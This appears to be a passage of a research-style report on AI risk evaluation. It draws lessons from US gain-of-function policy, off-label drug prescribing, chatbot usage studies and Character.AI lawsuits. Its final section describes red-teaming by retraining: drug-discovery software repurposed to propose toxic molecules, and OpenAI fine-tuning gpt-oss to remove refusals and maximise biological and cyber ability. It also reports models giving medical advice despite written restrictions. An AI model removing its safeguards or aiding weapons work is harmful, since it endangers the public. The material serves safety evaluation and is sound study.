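The new scope depended on how dangerous a pathogen could become, and its definition of "dangerous" relied on a high death rate. Covid-19 kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spread so widely that it was still a global disaster. In 2022, the advisory board proposed dropping the requirement for a high death rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times. So a scope based on outcomes can also go out of date if the people who write it are thinking of the last disaster.

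Whether the rules applied also depended on a study's funding. When a Boston University study caused a dispute in 2022, university officials said the rules did not cover it because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen policies into one, with a longer list of agents and closer scrutiny for work that might produce a pandemic pathogen. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the older rules, gave the new policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* gives its start date as 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump called for a replacement in an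 executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH withdrew its plans for carrying out the 2024 policy.

### How the 2026 test works

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which the government describes as a shift away from lists. Its seven outcomes are almost word for word the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, and the main changes are in the provisions around them.

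| | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 named agents and toxins | Any that can harm a living thing, or damage food, materials or natural resources |
| Outcomes covered | Seven | Nearly the same seven |
| If a project meets the test | Researcher and funder agree a plan to reduce the risk | No federal funding |
| If a project might meet it | Researcher assesses the risk | A single national body reviews it before funding |

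In general terms, the outcomes are making an agent more harmful; weakening immunity or vaccines against it; helping it resist treatment or escape detection; making it hardier or easier to spread; changing which hosts or tissues it can infect; making hosts more susceptible; and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. "Seeks" covers a project that aims at one of the outcomes, even if it fails, and "achieves" covers a project that produces one unexpectedly. "Has a substantial risk of achieving" covers a project that has done neither, because specialists can see that it might produce one.

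Suppose a team wants to improve a vaccine, but one of its experiments has a substantial risk of producing a version of the microbe that existing vaccines no longer stop. If the microbe could spread widely, oversight covers the experiment because of that risk, even though the team isn't seeking that version and may never produce it.

The condition about consequences keeps the test from covering most of microbiology. Examples of such consequences include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of farm exports. An experiment that made a minor garden fungus slightly hardier would produce a listed outcome but probably wouldn't qualify.

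Purpose still affects the review in two ways. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm it could do. Agency heads can also ask for a faster review of work that responds to a declared health emergency or is critical to national security, if the expected benefits exceed the risks. Neither provision exempts a project from review because its purpose is good.

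The policy also has a category wider than the banned research, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which can be funded after review. A project belongs there if specialists would expect one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", though, so it's unclear exactly where a non-trivial likelihood that requires review becomes a substantial risk that rules out funding.

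Researchers have to keep checking whether their project qualifies for oversight after the work begins. If a project that nobody had flagged seems as though it might qualify, the lead researcher should halt it, carry out a risk analysis with the institution's review committee, and tell the funder. If it may have crossed into the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. For projects that have already been through national review, a change in "context" can be enough to require a halt, even if the experiment is the same. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result, even through an honest oversight, could face penalties that include loss of funding and up to five years without federal life-science money.

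Federal agencies set up the national review body to replace separate judgements by different funders. Its members are officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement and cybersecurity, and they must have no conflicts of interest. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, and it must publish a yearly account of its recommendations. Calling it "independent" needs some qualification, since the government appoints it and the funding agency makes the final decision.

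All of this depends on researchers admitting that a project might qualify. Each lead researcher must declare in writing whether it does, the institution certifies the declaration, and the funder checks it. The review body may then audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative declarations each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. If it audited the full 25% and recognised every mistake it saw, it would have a 25% chance of catching any given wrong declaration and about a 76% chance of catching at least one of five (1 − 0.75⁵).

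It is too early to know how well any of this works. One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance, and another gave them 180. The shorter period ended in mid-November 2026. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed no NIH guidance on the policy.

### Designing on a computer

The ban does not cover developing software and computational models, or even using them to design new biological agents, as long as no foreign person, institution or country on the government's list of concerns is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes a plan to make what the computer designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy requires nothing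 more of the group.

There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. A design can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a live microbe, and that work gives others a chance to intervene. Sellers of synthetic DNA, for example, can screen orders. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter asking lawmakers to make such screening compulsory. NIH has told recipients of federal money that from July 2027 they must buy only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

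The exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, however. Under the policy, researchers should consider "informational" risks, and the possible harms to society include information hazards. A design for a dangerous agent is such a hazard. The National Academies identified computational modelling as a gap in 2017, and the advisory board was discussing the risks of software in 2022. The 2026 policy removed the list of agents but left this gap open, including for biological AI models, which people can retrain for purposes their developers did not intend.

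### The case against judging by outcome

Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy for being specific, was less happy with its successor. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that its possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected to the policy's broad categories, saying they would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit the work.

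These are predictions, and some come from people whose members or colleagues stand to lose grants. But something close to what they fear has already happened. After the executive order of May 2025, NIH suspended more than 40 research awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them, and a senior NIH official flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is an old disease that doctors can usually cure, so it is an unlikely candidate for an engineered pandemic. But it often resists drugs, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, which may explain some of the suspensions.

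According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious-disease institute identified projects that could potentially fall under the definition, then shortened the list to those they judged really did. NIH leadership called this inappropriate and ordered a pause for the full list. An outcome test requires experts to separate plausible dangers from remote ones, and it becomes very broad if officials act on everything that could potentially qualify.

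NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency has its own guidance. The suspensions came before the policy, however, and its review body is supposed to do the sorting that was missing in 2025.

A more basic problem is that an outcome test is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it. NIH asked the National Research Council what it would take to replace the select agent list with a system that predicted, from a DNA sequence, whether someone could use it to make an organism that should be regulated. The resulting 2010 National Academies report, which ScienceBlog covered, found that nobody could reliably make that prediction at the time. The list of names was crude, but officials could apply it. The science has since advanced, but the 2026 policy still relies on what specialists expect an experiment to do.

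Sam Weiss Evans, who wrote a paper for the Academies' 2017 study, argued that whether knowledge is a security concern depends on who uses it and on the other knowledge, resources and intentions it is combined with. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, who wanted to broaden the existing criteria, also expected the line to depend on context, including whether countermeasures were available. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI. But Imperiale and Relman thought some experiments were so risky and had so little benefit that nobody should do them. Their example was deliberately trying to find a form of HIV that spreads through the air.

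### What carries over to AI models

The bird flu researchers' purpose was sincere, but reviewers could learn almost nothing from it about what somebody else could do with the results. The same is true of a developer's honest description of a model as a customer-service assistant. For severe risks, it would make more sense to adapt the wording of the 2026 policy and ask whether a developer is seeking a dangerous ability, whether the model has already shown it, and whether there is a substantial risk that fine-tuning or new tools would bring it out. Some AI companies' capability thresholds work roughly like this.

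A fixed list of risks, such as the five in IMDA's guidance, has the same strengths and weaknesses as the list of fifteen agents in dual-use research oversight. Testers know what to test and can train for it, but a risk that is not on the list can go unexamined.

The audit of negative declarations seems the most useful practice for AI evaluators to copy, and they could do so with few resources. When a developer decides that a model doesn't need testing for some danger, there is usually no result for anyone to question. An outside body could pick a random sample of those decisions and run the tests anyway. The duty to reassess would also carry over, but a new round of fine-tuning or access to a new tool would trigger it instead of an unexpected laboratory result.

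Biologists often can't find out whether an experiment would produce a dangerous microbe without risking producing it, so reviewers have to rely on forecasts. Much of the vagueness in the 2026 policy comes from this. AI evaluators have it easier in this respect because they can usually put the model in a contained environment and see what it does. The containment has to hold, and if the model fails to do something dangerous, that may only mean the evaluator didn't try hard enough, but this test is still better than a panel's guess about "substantial risk".

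Other parts of dual-use research oversight have no good equivalent for AI models. Inspectors can visit a laboratory, count its samples and lock its freezers. A researcher who gets an alarming result can stop work and report it within 24 hours, while the microbe is still in the laboratory. A developer can't recall published weights, so stopping work after an alarming result wouldn't contain the model. In this respect, releasing weights is more like publishing a paper than running an experiment, and the Academies' preference for early intervention applies more strongly. Any assessment of what the model could become has to happen before release.

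Funding also gives the US government less control over AI. US policy could apply to a laboratory in the Netherlands because NIH was paying for the work, but private companies pay for most of the largest AI models. Even in biology, the White House acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

AI evaluators should be most wary of copying the computational exemption. It is defensible in biology because somebody has to turn a design into a living thing, which takes a laboratory and supplies that others can refuse to sell. A model that can break into computer networks needs no such step, because the code it writes can be used directly in an attack.

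## Surveys and records of off-label use, from medicines to chatbots

Reviewers of dual-use research have to rely on forecasts, but researchers who study medicines often have records of what a doctor prescribed and why. They can use these records to count off-label use and, with more work, to find out what happened to the patients.

### How often doctors prescribe off-label

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a nationally representative American survey from 2001 to study 160 commonly prescribed drugs. For each pairing of a drug with a diagnosis, they checked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that use and, if not, how much scientific evidence supported it. An estimated 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. About 15% of all use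 of these drugs was therefore both unapproved and poorly supported.

The off-label share varied widely between drugs. It was 81% for amitriptyline, an old antidepressant, and 46% for anticonvulsants as a group. For one anticonvulsant, gabapentin, it was 83%, so a review of only the approved uses would have missed most of what doctors prescribed it for. Off-label use of psychiatric drugs had some of the weakest support, with good evidence for only 4% of it.

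These figures are old, and newer ones are patchy. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (2025) calls comprehensive measurement "sparse". It cites a finding by Berger and colleagues that off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval. A regulator therefore can't count on doctors to stick to the approved use at first, while everyone learns how the drug behaves.

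Doctors often have good reasons to depart from the label. Sometimes no approved treatment exists, or the patient has tried the approved ones without success. Companies have historically left children and pregnant women out of clinical trials because of safety concerns, so doctors who treat them often have to prescribe off-label.

*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (2025) looked at Americans living outside institutions between 2016 and 2021. It found that 25% of prescription uses were off-label, close to the older estimate, and that 54% were contraindicated, meaning that something about the patient made the drug inadvisable. Only 33% of uses were for an approved purpose in a patient with no contraindication. By subtraction, about 42% were for an approved purpose in a patient with a contraindication. All of these would count as intended use if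 only the purpose were recorded.

The same study linked off-label and contraindicated use to worse health and more use of health care. But it looked at the population at a single point in time, and people who are already very ill are more likely to get unusual prescriptions. Researchers have to follow patients over time to learn whether off-label use does harm.

### What happened to the patients in Quebec

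Radley and colleagues did not assess patient safety, as Dartmouth Medicine noted in an article on their work. The best-known attempt to do so for adults is *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016). The researchers used electronic records from primary care clinics in Quebec, whose software let doctors record why they prescribed a drug and how the treatment turned out. The study covered 151,305 new prescriptions for 46,021 patients between 2005 and 2009. The researchers followed each prescription until the patient stopped taking the drug, the treatment ended or the study closed at the end of 2010.

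According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. The researchers found 3,484 adverse drug events, in which a drug harmed a patient. These occurred 19.7 times per 10,000 months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 times for on-label treatment.

Eguale and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between the groups and calculated hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.44 means that, at any given point in treatment, an adverse event was 44% more likely with off-label use than with on-label use.

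| Type of use | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 1 (comparison group) | |
| All off-label | 1.44 | 1.30 to 1.60 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 1.54 | 1.37 to 1.72 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.38 |

The extra risk was concentrated in uses that nobody had studied well. Eguale and colleagues concluded that off-label use backed by strong evidence was as safe as on-label use. That is a little too confident, because only about 3,400 prescriptions were in this group and the confidence interval includes a risk 38% higher. Still, whether a use is on the label seems to matter less than whether someone has tested the drug for it.

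The study can't prove that off-label prescribing caused the additional adverse events. Dreischulte, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, was not surprised by the results, because patients who receive drugs off-label are likely to be more vulnerable to begin with. That may be why the companies left them out of the trials. Other factors had much larger associations with harm. The hazard ratio was 3.23 for patients on five to seven drugs and 6.33 for drugs against infections.

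Surprisingly, patients with greater continuity of care had more recorded adverse events, with a hazard ratio of 1.19 for each step up the index. Perhaps a doctor who knows a patient well is more likely to notice and record a side effect, which would make the records uneven.

The Quebec figures fit the expected-harm sum, with off-label and on-label use as the two settings. If p is the off-label share of treatment time, then

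19.7p + 12.5(1 − p) = 13.2,

where 13.2 is the overall rate of adverse events per 10,000 months. This gives a p of about 0.10, so off-label use took up about a tenth of treatment time and accounted for roughly one in seven adverse events. A safety review limited to approved uses would have covered most of the recorded harm.

That result is reassuring about intended use, but it depends on two features of medicine that chatbots mostly lack. A doctor screened each of these off-label uses and presumably rejected many worse ideas. The drug was also the same substance whatever the doctor prescribed it for, so much of what the approval trials found about side effects still applied. In that respect, drug trials partly serve as model-level evaluations, even though approval is for a particular use.

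### How approval depends on intended use

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to show that it is safe and effective for its intended uses. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* uses "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. Side effects that are acceptable in a cancer drug might be unacceptable in a headache pill, so a finding that a drug is safe for one condition does not apply to another. Once the drug is on the market, doctors may generally prescribe it for anything they judge medically appropriate, but the company may promote it only for the approved uses.

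Regulators look beyond what a company says a product is for. Under the device regulation in the eCFR, evidence of intent can include advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. If a company prints one use on the label but its sales staff promote another, the second use may therefore count as intended. A distributor who intends a product for a new use must supply new labelling for that use. FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021) amended the intended-use rules for both drugs and devices.

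Under the regulation, a company's knowledge that healthcare providers use its authorised device for something else does not alone make that other use intended. This sensibly protects companies, since otherwise any popular off-label use would oblige them to seek a new approval. But it leaves a gap in testing, because a company can know about a common use and have no duty under this rule to show that it is safe.

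The wording protects only companies that already have authorisation for a device, and it mentions only use by healthcare providers. The developer of a general chatbot usually has no such authorisation, and most people who ask it about their symptoms are not healthcare providers. On a plain reading, the developer's knowledge of how people use the chatbot could count for more than a device maker's. Whether the chatbot is a medical device is a separate legal question.

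Regulators rely heavily on evidence gathered after a drug is approved to learn about uses outside its label. *Off-Label Medication*, a review, lists the main methods as reports of side effects, observational studies, patient registries and further clinical trials. It cites 820 serious adverse events, 130 of them fatal, from the European Medicines Agency's database for 2001 to 2004. Such a count can alert a regulator to a problem, but it can't show how risky a use was without the number of patients who took the drugs. Eguale and colleagues could calculate a rate because their records included patients who weren't harmed. They wanted future record systems to include the reason for every prescription so that others could calculate rates too.

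### Medical advice from products that disclaim it

Calling a chatbot's use "off-label" stretches the term a little, because no regulator has approved the chatbot for anything. The nearest thing to a label is the developer's terms and instructions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that general-purpose language models come with statements against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly does so.

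In an online survey of 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024, Blease and colleagues found that 20% used tools such as ChatGPT in their clinical work. More than a quarter of those doctors used them to suggest possible diagnoses. In the same year, the American health research organisation KFF found that about one adult in six asked a chatbot for health information at least once a month. These numbers have probably risen since. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026, the company said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

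Users are also less likely now to see a medical disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tested successive language models on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. When models interpreted mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The terms of service may still state the intended use, but users with a medical question are unlikely to read them.

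A developer might instead instruct the model itself to keep to its intended use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025), which Weissman discusses in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. FDA guidance describes which software for supporting clinical decisions counts as a medical device. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 examples of answers that would keep them from counting as devices. They then posed as a clinician describing a case and asking for more advice as the patient's condition changed. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, they ran every combination five times.

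Both models still gave the kind of advice that would make them devices, most often in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter, which is a job for trained staff.

The experiment shows that a written restriction, even one with examples, did not keep these models within a stated purpose, but not that their advice was harmful. A model that refused to tell a bystander how to respond to a cardiac arrest would have followed its instructions, and the patient might have died as a result. Trials with physicians and patients are needed to find out whether such advice leads to better or worse decisions. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

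The line between device and non-device can also move while a model stays the same. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will be less strict with certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a healthcare provider. So an answer that resembled a regulated device's output in 2025 may attract no enforcement in 2026. Because "device-like" is a legal category, a developer can't use it to measure danger.

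Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device, even though OpenAI has said it is not for diagnosis or treatment. They think its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care, and that the product lacks real safeguards against other uses on a large scale. Their argument relies on objective intent, the idea that if a company builds a product for health questions and invites people to ask them, its disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about what the product is for.

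Experts have expressed some concern about this, but there is less data on it. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI compiles the list with input from engineers, clinicians and other specialists, so the ranking reflects their judgement and doesn't measure how often injuries occur.

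### Whether a medical language model can have a fixed intended use

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that the problem remains even when a company turns a general model into a specialised medical product with a proper label. Their article, in the Journal of Law, Medicine and Ethics, concerns the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which follows the usual product-safety sequence and adds monitoring after release. Onitiu and colleagues call this "forward-walking" because every later step depends on the stated intended use.

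They imagine a language model that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients for suspected lung cancer. Its label covers patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms and excludes emergency care. One doctor uploads an X-ray and asks for a report on suspicious signs of cancer. Another uploads an X-ray and asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The second request is a natural one to type into the same box, but it has the product assess a different disease. The doctor could not have made that request of a traditional image classifier that outputs only "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

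Onitiu and colleagues also argue that attempts to reduce one risk can leave others in place. Suppose the model invents symptoms that are not in a patient's notes. Reviewers can penalise plainly false statements, but they may miss an invented symptom that is a real sign of pneumonia when the patient doesn't have pneumonia. The manufacturer also has to decide how severe such inventions are in general. If it assumes the worst case, the product looks unusable, and if it assumes a mild one, a fatal error may be overlooked. A severity score makes much more sense for a particular task than for everything the model might be asked.

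Their third argument is weaker. They say that a medical model may learn new diseases or patient groups while in use, which would take it beyond its approval. A model can respond to new material within a conversation, but a manufacturer can lock the model's parameters so that nothing carries over to the next patient. The change in such a product usually comes from the range of questions doctors ask it. That is still a problem for the manufacturer, but one it can watch for by monitoring the questions.

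As a remedy, Onitiu and colleagues propose working backwards. The manufacturer first explores what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering medical questions, and then asks which uses could follow. It then specifies which questions doctors may ask and how they should phrase them, records the remaining risks for each, and plans to monitor those it cannot remove. The manufacturer bases the intended use on this testing and keeps revising it. Onitiu and colleagues see this as an addition to the existing process. It would also require developers of general models to share more information, since a manufacturer may know little about the model it has built on.

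Medicine has long coped with a gap between what a product can do and what its label says, as the gabapentin figures show, without abandoning intended use. It is also hard to say where working backwards would stop, because an open-ended conversation has so many foreseeable uses that a manufacturer could test for years and still miss the one that a particular hospital adopts. Hospitals can see how their own staff use a product, so they should probably do some of the monitoring. But the gabapentin comparison favours Onitiu and colleagues in one respect. A doctor who prescribes off-label does so deliberately and can look up the label, whereas the doctor who asked about an abscess may not have known that she had gone beyond the intended use.

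The FDA is now asking similar questions about medical devices that use generative AI. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) invites comments on how to assess the devices' risks before and after they reach the market. According to the regulatory affairs publication RAPS, the risks listed include uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use and limited knowledge of the underlying third-party model. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The question was therefore still largely theoretical for regulated products, while people were getting their medical advice from products outside the regulatory system.

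One idea in the paper would make assessment depend less on a single use. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is considering a "competency-based approach", similar to how doctors are evaluated. A medical licence doesn't list the diseases its holder may treat. Weissman had suggested a similar authorisation for "generalized" decision support, though he doubted that anyone yet knew how to ensure safety across such a wide range of tasks. The comparison with doctors also leaves out much of what makes licensing work, including years of supervised practice and the prospect of losing the licence.

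Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes another option, in which information about an underlying model would be submitted in a separate file. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for any device use, and each company that built a device on the model would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The work would be divided much as it is between the retailer and its model's developer, with a regulator checking both parts. The FDA has not yet chosen an approach. The comment period closed on 19 October, and in November Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments.

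### What people ask general chatbots to do

The most detailed public account of chatbot use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), draws on the developer's own records. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total in a year. Most messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only about 4% involved programming, but the sample covered consumer accounts and left out companies that connect to the model through their own software.

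Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% comes to more than 300 million messages a week. An evaluator who excluded every use below 2% as marginal would have excluded those messages.

Unlike Radley and colleagues, the researchers couldn't calculate an off-label rate, because ChatGPT has no label to compare the messages with. It is sold as a general assistant, so asking it about a divorce is arguably an intended use. The records don't show what people did with the answers. The researchers also excluded users who said they were under 18, one of the groups an evaluator would most want to know about.

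Other developers' figures on emotional use are similarly low. Anthropic reported in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. But a person who depends on a chatbot may account for only a few of its conversations, so it also helps to count people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would presumably have been in distress without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots caused the distress, but it does show that models need to be tested in such conversations.

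Researchers at MIT and OpenAI sought stronger evidence of causation with a four-week trial of 981 people in 2025. They randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this finding has the same weakness as the Quebec study, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

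Company records are a poor source of information about people who hide their purpose, such as criminals, and don't cover the use of downloaded models. Surveys can partly cover that use because respondents report on all the AI products they use.

### Children, companions and Character.AI

Surveys are also the better source on young users, who may give a false age when they open an account. A 2026 Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Yet about 93% of all those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person.

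OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026) reported a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, so a 10-year-old with an ordinary account is not one of its stated users. Some other products allow younger children with parental supervision, and the survey figure doesn't separate permitted from unpermitted use. Even so, an evaluator who assumed that all users were adults would be wrong about many of them.

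Character.AI shows how serious the consequences of that assumption can be. The company let people hold long conversations with invented characters, many of them created by other users, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that his attachment to one of its characters had contributed to his death. Other families later sued too. In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

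Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the sale would not include the accounts or data of users under 18.

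For American teenagers, this was mostly not off-label use. Character.AI's terms had allowed users aged 13 and over, and the product was designed for conversations with characters. An evaluator who tested only intended uses and took the terms literally would have had to include 13-year-olds who talked to the same character every night for months. The case is therefore stronger evidence against describing intended use carelessly than against using it to decide which risks to test.

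A model-level evaluation might have found some of the danger by testing whether the model encouraged self-harm when a user raised the subject, or how its answers changed over a very long conversation. It would have been less likely to find a harm that came from a particular character, the app's design and a teenager's circumstances at home. Better age checks and alerts to parents might have helped more than either test.

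Neither the lawsuits nor a bankruptcy can establish how often the product harmed anyone. To find out, researchers would need to follow young people who used such companions and similar young people who didn't, as Eguale and colleagues followed patients prescribed drugs on and off label, but with a better record of how vulnerable each person was at the start.

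## Experiments that retrain a model for another purpose

Experimenters can look for uses that surveys and records miss because nobody has found them yet. They do this by retraining a model for another purpose and measuring what it can then do. One of the best-known early examples came from a small drug company that had never considered its software dangerous.

### Drug-discovery software that looked for poisons

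Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. In 2020, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its researchers wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us" (quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

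The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, changed the scoring so that toxicity raised a molecule's score. The program ran overnight on a 2015 Mac. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than the known ones. Urbina said the process had felt no different from the company's ordinary drug searches.

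An evaluation limited to intended use would have tested whether the software found promising drugs and screened out harmful ones. A good result on the second test would have been a warning, even though it looked reassuring, because software that can identify toxic molecules to avoid them can also be used to find them. The company couldn't remove that ability without making its drug candidates less safe.

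Urbina and Ekins made none of the molecules. They didn't even use the computer to narrow the list, because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory could fail in practice. The experiment shows that changing the software's purpose took almost no effort, but not how many of the 40,000 predicted molecules anyone could make or how toxic they would be.

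Ekins and his colleagues suggested offering such software through an online service that could check users' identities and limit their requests. A developer who releases a model's weights gives up that option.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model in two sizes. Developers had usually estimated the harm from such a release by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests, but this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model before release to be as capable as possible at two kinds of harm.

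The researchers first decided to imitate an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so has a reason to download one.

The study did not cover richer attackers or some well-meaning companies. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Like the bird flu researchers, the start-up would have a good purpose but could still make something dangerous public.

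OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It had already found that the unmodified model was below the "High" level in all three. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their experiments because they thought the model was too far from High for more fine-tuning to matter.

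Wallace and colleagues retrained the model in two ways. The first was meant to stop it refusing unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero while its scores on general tests held up. The second was meant to raise its ability in a particular field. For biology, the model trained on specialist material and practised using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained on hacking puzzles like those used in competitions. The researchers point out that the second kind need not be malicious, since someone could raise the same abilities while trying to build a better science assistant or a better tool for defending networks.

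They compared the results with three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also had scores from human experts on some tests.

Refusals can make a model's test score misleading. On one biology test, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After retraining, it did better than the human experts.

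The other biology results were less dramatic. Retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost to it on the other three. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had built training data for that skill. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison.

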